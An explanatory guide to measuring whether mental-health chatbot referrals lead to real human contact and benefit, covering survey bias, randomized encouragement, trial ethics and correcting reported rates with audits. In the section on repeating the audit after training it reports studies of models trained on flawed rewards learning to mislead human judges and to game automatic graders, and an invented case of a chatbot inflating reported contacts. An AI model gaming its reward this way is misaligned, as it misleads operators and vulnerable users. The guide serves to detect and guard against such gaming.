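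A service can also do harm by raising someone's hopes and then leaving them to wait. Marjorie Wallace, chief executive of the charity Sane, told the BBC that this could push patients toward self-harm. Paul Williams, a former police officer with post-traumatic stress disorder, tried to take his own life while waiting for therapy, though he said he wasn't blaming the delays. In a less serious case from the navigator program, a Spanish speaker emailed and phoned an agency that promised to send application information. The information never arrived, and the person gave up.

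A follow-up can include the question "Did anything happen because of this contact that you didn't want?" Partner services can report how often they sent police without the caller's agreement. The operator should publish these harms separately and not subtract them from the improvements. A service where 50 of 100 contacts help and 10 do harm has the same net result as one where 40 help and none do harm, but few people would consider the two equally good.

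### Four ways to measure benefit

| Measure | Burden | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| One question about whether the person got what they needed | A few seconds | Grateful people say yes, and unhappy ones may not reply |
| A symptom scale before and after | A few minutes, twice | People seek help when they feel worst, so many improve anyway |
| Continued care | None for the user if the provider reports it | People leave because they have recovered or because they have given up |
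| Later need for emergency help | None for the user, but the operator needs access to medical records | Going to an emergency room can be the right decision |

The single question should name the destination, for example "Did you get what you needed from the person you talked to at the clinic?" Answers to a general satisfaction question can mix opinions of the referrer with opinions of the service it referred people to. Nevada 2-1-1 (2017) reported that 88% of callers were happy with its service. Of the 139 who were unhappy, 46 said they hadn't got the help they wanted from the organization they contacted afterwards. "Partly" should be a separate answer. The 2023 helpline report groups people whose needs were met with those whose needs were partly met. That group includes 48 of the 85 people its addiction line called back, so a reader can't tell how many got everything they needed.

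A symptom scale is more detailed. The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, has nine questions and gives a score from 0 to 27. Suppose a woman's score moves between 10 and 20 from week to week. She calls a helpline in a week when it is 20, and two weeks later it is 15. The call may have helped, but her score would probably have fallen anyway because 20 is the top of her usual range, an effect called regression to the mean. A chatbot also shouldn't make someone in immediate danger answer nine questions before reaching a counselor, so the first score often has to come from an earlier date.

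Continued care is easy to count if a clinic already reports attendance. But an attendance log can't distinguish patients who stopped coming because they felt better from those who still needed treatment. The BBC reported NHS estimates that around 100,000 patients a year who still needed treatment dropped out between the first and second sessions. Counting attendance also makes a therapist look effective when patients keep coming without improving.

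Emergency visits and hospital admissions can be counted from records, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. They are also rare, so an operator would need many thousands of users to detect a change. An increase can also mean that the contact helped, because a counselor who persuades a suicidal caller to go to hospital adds to the count and may have saved a life.

The answer can also depend on when it is measured. Almost half of the people surveyed in the navigator program had a new need about six months after their first screening. A landlord may accept a late payment in March and evict the tenant in August. For routine use, it seems enough to ask one question after a few weeks, and to use a symptom scale and medical records only in a smaller study of people who have agreed to it.

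### Why callers and non-callers can't be compared directly

Comparing users who made contact with users who didn't may not show whether the contact helped, because the two groups usually differed beforehand.

In an invented example, contact raises every user's chance of improving by 10 percentage points.

| | Mild distress | Severe distress |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 600 | 400 |
| Make contact | 60 | 160 |
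| Chance of improving without contact | 70% | 20% |
| Chance of improving with contact | 80% | 30% |

Of the 220 people who make contact, 96 (44%) improve, compared with 426 (55%) of the 780 who don't. Contact helps everyone, but it appears to do harm because most people who make contact are in severe distress.

The bias can also make contact look more helpful than it was. People with savings, a supportive relative or some hope of getting better may be more likely both to call and to recover. An operator could compare people with the same level of distress, but it would rarely know about these other differences.

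Research on patients leaving psychiatric hospitals has the same difficulty. If fewer suicides occur among patients who see a clinician within seven days of discharge, the visit may have protected them, or the patients who missed it may already have been at higher risk because they were homeless or planning to die. And if staff book the earliest visits for the patients they worry about most, a helpful visit could appear to increase the risk of suicide.

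### Randomizing the encouragement

An operator can use a randomized encouragement design, which randomly varies how strongly the chatbot encourages users to talk to a counselor, because the operator can't randomly decide who does.

Suppose an operator shows half its users the usual referral and the other half a stronger one, and later measures improvement in everyone, whether or not they called.

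| | Usual wording | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| Made contact | 20% | 30% |
| Improved | 40% | 42% |

For every 100 users, the stronger wording leads 10 more to make contact and 2 more to improve. If contact explains both extra improvements, they came from those 10 people. The estimated benefit is

(42 − 40) / (30 − 20) = 0.20

or 20 percentage points among people whom the stronger wording moved to make contact. It doesn't apply to the 20 who would have called anyway or the 70 who didn't call even with the stronger wording. The calculation also assumes that the wording put nobody off. If it persuaded 13 people and annoyed 3 others out of calling, the difference would still be 10, but the 20 points would no longer describe any particular group.

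With 1,000 users in each group, the 2-point difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Dividing both by 0.10 gives an estimated benefit of 20 points with a standard error of about 22 points, so the operator couldn't distinguish the benefit from zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 2-point difference, the operator would need results from about 9,500 users in each group. If 41% of users answered, as in the Koko trial, it would have to enroll about 46,000 people in total.

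Missing confirmations make the benefit look larger. If the operator learns of only half the contacts in each group, it records contact rates of 10% and 15%. It then divides 2 by the 5-point difference and reports a 40-point benefit, twice the real one.

Researchers have randomized encouragement on a helpline before. Veeva's *Integrating Cancer Control Referrals and Navigators Into United Way 211 Missouri* describes a trial in which callers received a phone referral alone, messages tailored to help them act on it, a navigator, or nothing. The trial's planned outcome was use of cancer services. To find out whether the contact helped, a chatbot operator would also have to measure whether users' situations improved.

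### When the wording itself helps

The division is valid only if the stronger wording helps people solely by getting them to make contact. Economists call this assumption the exclusion restriction, and a supportive conversation can easily violate it. If the stronger wording includes "You've been carrying this alone for weeks, and I'm sorry," some users may feel better without contacting anyone.

Suppose comfort alone accounts for one of the two extra improvements. Contact then explains only the other, and its benefit is 1/10, or 10 points. If comfort accounts for both, the contacts made no difference. The estimate can also be too low. If the stronger wording upsets enough people to prevent one improvement per 100 users, contact must have produced three, and its benefit is 30 points.

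The navigator program may be a real case of this. Although offering people a navigator didn't measurably increase their use of community services, later spending on their care fell by 3% for those on Medicaid and 4% for those on Medicare, according to CMS. In the third report, Beil and colleagues accepted results with *p*-values up to 0.10, a looser threshold than usual. However, *Accountable Health Communities (AHC) Model Evaluation Final Report* (Beil, He and colleagues, 2026) used more data and again found lower spending and less hospital use.

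They suggest that navigators built trust and reminded people of medical appointments, which could have kept them out of hospital even if their housing or food problems remained. These explanations are plausible but untested. Anyone who assumed the offer worked only through community services would have divided a real saving by a difference close to zero, and so credited food banks and housing offices with an enormous effect.

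The assumption that the wording helps only by leading to contact is more believable if the operator keeps the sympathetic sentences identical and changes only the practical part, such as giving the user a button that places the call instead of a phone number. The operator can also look at people who could not have reached anyone, for example because the local service was closed all weekend. If these people improve more with the stronger wording, the wording must be helping in some other way.

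If the assumption still looks doubtful, the operator can report the 2-point difference without dividing it. That difference measures the stronger wording's overall effect on users, whether or not the effect came through contact with a helper, and is enough to choose between the two versions.

### Experimenting on people in distress

Many people would object to a company running an experiment on suicidal users, who can't give careful consent during a crisis and may not know that another version of the message exists. The company also has a commercial interest in the result.

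Operators already change their chatbots' wording, and a change released to everyone is an experiment without a comparison group, so nobody may notice if the new wording makes things worse. Random assignment is easier to defend when clinicians don't know which version is better and would be willing to use either.

Every user should get at least the help they would have had without the study. In the navigator program, the control group still received usual care and a list of services, and in the Koko trial, both groups saw the crisis resources. A control group that receives nothing may be acceptable in a trial of cancer-screening referrals, but a chatbot shouldn't withhold a crisis number for the sake of a comparison. The stronger version also can't use guilt, false promises or repeated requests after a refusal, even if these would lead more people to call.

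The operator should enroll only people who agreed in advance, even though this makes the sample less representative. An ethics committee outside the company should approve both wordings. A separate group should watch for deaths, police involvement and complaints during the trial and have the power to stop it early. The outcome survey arrives weeks later, when the person answering may be in danger again, so its first screen should offer a way to reach a counselor.

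## Combining the methods and estimating the true rate

An operator that wants to know how many users reached a human will usually need two measures, one that is easy to collect for every user and a more reliable one for a small group. The table compares the four kinds of evidence the operator can choose from.

| Method | Gaming by the model | Burden on the user | Privacy | Contact or benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
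| Asking in the conversation | Easy, unless fixed software asks the question | One question, which can feel like pressure | The question can expose a user who shares a device | Reported contact |
| Asking hours or weeks later | Harder, but the model can influence answers and who replies | One message, which many people ignore | The notification can reveal that someone sought help | Reported contact and, after a few weeks, reported benefit |
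| Report from the service | Hard to fake, but the model can push unneeded appointments | Little beyond giving consent | Reveals which service the person used, unless the service sends only totals | Contact; benefit only if the service measures it |
| Platform signals | Very easy for taps | None | Mild for total counts, severe for location or call logs | Usually neither |

A report from the service is the best evidence that a user made contact, but such reports rarely exist for friends, shelters or anonymous crisis lines. Asking the user works for nearly every destination, but the answers are wrong more often. An operator can ask users routinely and, where reports exist, compare the two to estimate how often users' answers are wrong.

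### A procedure

1. Choose the purpose. Comparing two chatbot versions requires a trustworthy difference, publishing a contact rate requires a trustworthy level, and training requires a measure the model can't easily influence.
2. Choose the event that counts as contact at each destination, and the time allowed for it, before seeing any results.
3. Run a light routine measure on everyone who agrees. For most destinations this means one fixed question.
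4. Draw an audit sample, a small random group of the same users who have consented to closer checking, and find out from better evidence whether they made contact.
5. Correct the routine figure with the error rates from the audit.
6. Publish the result with its margin of error, the size of the audit, and the shares of users who agreed and answered.

The audit has to include users who said no and users who never answered, because checking only the yes answers can't reveal contacts that the routine measure missed. A rural clinic in Uganda had lost track of 829 of the 3,628 patients who had started HIV treatment there. *Retention in Care and Connection to Care among HIV-Infected Patients* describes how researchers looked for 128 of them and got news of 111, of whom 79 were alive. They interviewed 48 in person and found that 35 were in care. Anyone relying on the clinic's records would have counted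 all 35 as failures. Patients who were easy to find may have been more likely to be in care, so 35 out of 48 probably isn't the right rate for everyone the clinic had lost.

An operator can check a larger share of silent users than of other users, as long as it weights each result by the inverse of that user's chance of being checked, which restores the right proportions. *Retention and viral suppression in a cohort of HIV patients* used such weights to revise figures from clinics in Zambia.

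### Correcting the reported rate

The correction comes from medical screening. A test misses some sick people and wrongly flags some healthy ones, so the share of positive tests is a poor estimate of how common the disease is. Rogan and Gladen gave the adjustment in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

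For referrals, the terms mean the following:

- The reported rate is the share of users whom the routine measure records as having made contact.
- Sensitivity is the share of users who did make contact whom the measure records as having made it. It is the confirmation rate of the routine measure.
- Specificity is the share of users who made no contact whom the measure correctly records as not having made it.

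Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain the formula in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Some yes answers come from people who made contact (sensitivity × true rate), and the rest come from people who didn't ((1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)). Setting the sum equal to the reported rate and solving for the true rate gives the formula.

In a hypothetical example, 30% of 1,000 users report contact, and an audit finds that these reports have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. The true rate is then (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.75, or 20%. This means 200 users made contact and 180 of them said they had, but 120 of the 800 who made no contact also said they had.

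The formula can give impossible answers. If only 10% had reported contact, the same error rates would put the true rate at about −7%. A negative result can occur by chance in a small audit, or because the error rates came from people unlike the ones being measured. The formula also fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because a yes is then equally likely whether or not contact happened.

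### Why the audit must be repeated after training

Now the operator trains the chatbot on the reports, and the reported rate rises to 45%.

| | Before training | After training, old error rates | After training, new audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported rate | 30% | 45% | 45% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Estimated true rate | 20% | 40% | 18% |

Using the old error rates, the operator would report that contact had doubled. The new audit shows that it probably hasn't risen at all. Of every 1,000 users, about 182 now make contact, and 164 of them say so. The chatbot now leads more people to say yes when they reached nobody, and 286 of the other 818 do so.

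*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured a similar drop in specificity with real people. They judged a small model's answers within a few minutes, before and after the model was trained on a reward meant to imitate human judgment. On one set of reading questions, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, so their specificity fell from 0.59 to 0.35. On programming tasks it fell from 0.70 to 0.52. The model's accuracy hardly improved. The judges spent about as long on each answer as before, so they hadn't become lazier.

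Specificity doesn't always fall during training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical questions with an automatic grader and had three stronger models check the grader's decisions. With a weak grader, the share of newly credited points that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. But a good result in the first audit doesn't guarantee that training will go well. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, a checker that wrongly accepted fewer answers at the start led to worse training than one that wrongly accepted more, because its mistakes all pushed the model in the same direction.

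Reusing old error rates can reverse a comparison between two versions. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions, with a third model as the grader. The first model was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but when Fiedler corrected both results with the same set of error rates, it appeared 33 points less accurate. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that this can happen even if users' questions stay the same, because a new version answers them differently. It recommends checking the error rates for each version and, if they no longer fit, measuring them again or making no claim about the level of the true rate.

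The operator also has to keep audit results out of the chatbot's training reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model against a flawed checker while an exact checker, which didn't affect training, scored the same answers. The flawed checker's score reached 0.940 while the exact checker's fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Without the exact score, the training would have looked successful. Rewarding the chatbot for audit results could train it to influence the audited users too, and would leave the operator with no independent evidence. For each audit, the operator should freeze the version it wants to test and then sample new users.

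### How many people to audit

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty of a corrected rate, which includes the uncertainty in the error rates themselves. Applied to the invented case, with 10,000 routine answers and a random audit of 200 users, it gives these approximate 95% margins:

| Method | Before training (20%) | After training (18%) |
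|---|---|---|
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | ± 6.5 points | ± 11.5 points |
| Audit sample alone | ± 5.5 points | ± 5.3 points |
| Audit and routine answers combined | ± 4.2 points | ± 4.8 points |

The audit can rule out the claimed 40%, but it can't show whether contact rose or fell slightly. Collecting more routine answers would barely help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the audit. To reduce the correction's margin to 3 points, the operator would need to audit about 1,100 users before training and 4,400 after it.

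The correction does worse here than reporting the contact rate among the 200 audited users, because it uses the audit only to estimate error rates and ignores its direct evidence about contact. The third method, prediction-powered inference, uses the audit for both purposes. Suppose 22% of the audited users made contact, and 33% of the audited users reported contact, compared with 30% of all users. The audited group probably made contact slightly more often than users overall, so the method lowers the 22% estimate by part of that three-point difference, to about 20%.

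Rogan and Gladen's correction is still the better choice when the audited users have a different contact rate from the other users, for example because the operator recruited extra people who had kept appointments. The correction works if the error rates are the same in both groups. Fiedler found the combined method more reliable overall, provided each version had its own audit.

Small audits can make the correction almost useless. In one HIV survey, 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive. Edwards and colleagues corrected this to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 points because the specificity came from only 32 people without HIV. In the German comparison of questionnaires with insurance claims, Garcia and colleagues found a sensitivity of 64.8% and a specificity of 46.2% for outpatient visits, but the specificity was based on only 13 people with no recorded visit. With those rates,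 the correction would divide by 0.11, so a one-point change in the reported rate would change the corrected rate by nine points.

These margins are good enough for planning. For publication, the operator should use an adjusted interval, such as the one Lee and colleagues provide, because *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that Rogan and Gladen's original interval performs poorly.

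### When the better evidence is incomplete

An operator that can audit only partner clinics learns the error rates only for clinics. People may answer a question about a friend less accurately, since it's easier to stretch what counts as a talk. If specificity were 0.75 for friends instead of 0.85, the same 30% reported rate would mean a true rate of about 8% instead of 20%. The operator should publish corrected rates only for the destinations it audited and label the other rates as uncorrected.

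Even a clinic's records leave out people who found help elsewhere. *Estimating retention in HIV care accounting for patient transfers* concluded that retention across South Africa was probably much higher than single-clinic records suggested, because patients who left one clinic often continued care at another. Drapeau and colleagues warn that the insurance records in their Québec study were also an imperfect standard and didn't cover psychologists, other therapists or support groups.

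Such gaps can make honest users look mistaken. If 40 of the 120 yes answers that looked false in the invented case came from people who had seen a therapist outside the partner clinic, the true rate was 24%, higher than the audit's estimate.

When a user and a clinic disagree, the operator shouldn't automatically believe the clinic. It can ask the user where and when the conversation took place, and ask the clinic to check for a misspelled name or an appointment nobody updated. Some cases will stay unresolved. Of 200 audited users, perhaps 26 have a contact that both sources confirm, 6 have one that only the clinic recorded, and 18 report one that the clinic can't find. The contact rate is then 13% if both sources must confirm the contact and 25% if either is enough, and the operator should publish both rates.

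### Three schemes

**A crisis line, without identifiers.** The chatbot gives everyone the same code, as in the shelter example, and counselors ask for it at the end of a call if the caller seems able to answer. Suppose the operator referred 2,000 people and the line reports that 90 callers with the code talked to a counselor. Under the same assumptions as for the shelter, at least 4.5% made contact.

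For the audit, researchers interview volunteers who agreed in advance and can show the call on their own phones. If 30 of the 50 who spoke to a counselor gave the code, the code's sensitivity is 0.60 and the estimated contact rate is about 7.5%, with a range of roughly 5% to 10%. The operator can compare two chatbot versions by giving each a different code, but it can't reward individual conversations. If the line can't take part, randomized response could add a noisy answer from the user's app.

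For **a therapist booked through a partner**, the user approves the booking on a fixed screen and decides separately whether the clinic may report back. Clinic staff, not the chatbot, record whether the first session took place, and the operator keeps "no" separate from "unknown". The audit asks a random group of consenting users whether they saw a therapist on the recorded date, and asks those without a record whether they saw someone else. A few weeks later, one question about whether they got what they needed gives some evidence of benefit. Only this scheme of the three might support a small training reward, with refusals and missed appointments treated as warnings.

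**A friend.** The routine measure is one question, such as "Since Monday, have you and your friend talked about what's been going on, or not?" The operator skips it if the user declined the suggestion or may be at risk from someone at home. The operator reports the share of users who said yes, with non-response bounds showing how much the users who didn't answer could change the result. In a small audit, the user and the friend agree beforehand that the friend may answer the same question. Friends who agree are probably more supportive than most, so the error rates from the audit may not apply to other users. The share who said yes is useful for spotting a large change between versions, but too weak for training.

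### What to ask about a published figure

*Measures of Referral vs Receipt of Social Services* (Johnson, McPeek Hinz and colleagues, 2024) shows how misleading a success rate can be. Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, used a platform that connected patients to help with food, housing and bills. The platform reported the share of cases that organizations had closed, which was 99% in one five-month period and 93% in another a year later. People received help in only 65% and then 38% of cases. Government funding shrank between the two periods. For food, the one need that kept its funding, the share of cases in which people received help hardly changed (76% and 71%).

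Both rates divide by cases. The 115,316 referrals in the study became 83,365 cases, so a rate per referral would have been lower.

An outside reader can ask a chatbot company the following about its "successful referrals":

- What event did the company count? A tap, a booking and a closed case can all happen without contact.
- What did it divide by, and how did it treat people who declined or never answered? *Enhancing cancer care through digital social care referrals* compares its own 39% connection rate with rates of 10% to 23% elsewhere, but such figures are comparable only if each study counted and divided in the same way.
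- Who confirmed the contact, and did anyone get paid for it?
- How often is the measure wrong in each direction, and how many people did the audit include?
- Did the company train the chatbot on this measure, or use it to choose between versions? If so, did it audit the version that people now use?
- Which destinations does the figure leave out, and did the chatbot start recommending them less?
- How many of these people would have made contact anyway? A randomized comparison can answer this, but a count of contacts can't.
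- Did the contact help, and how often did it do harm?
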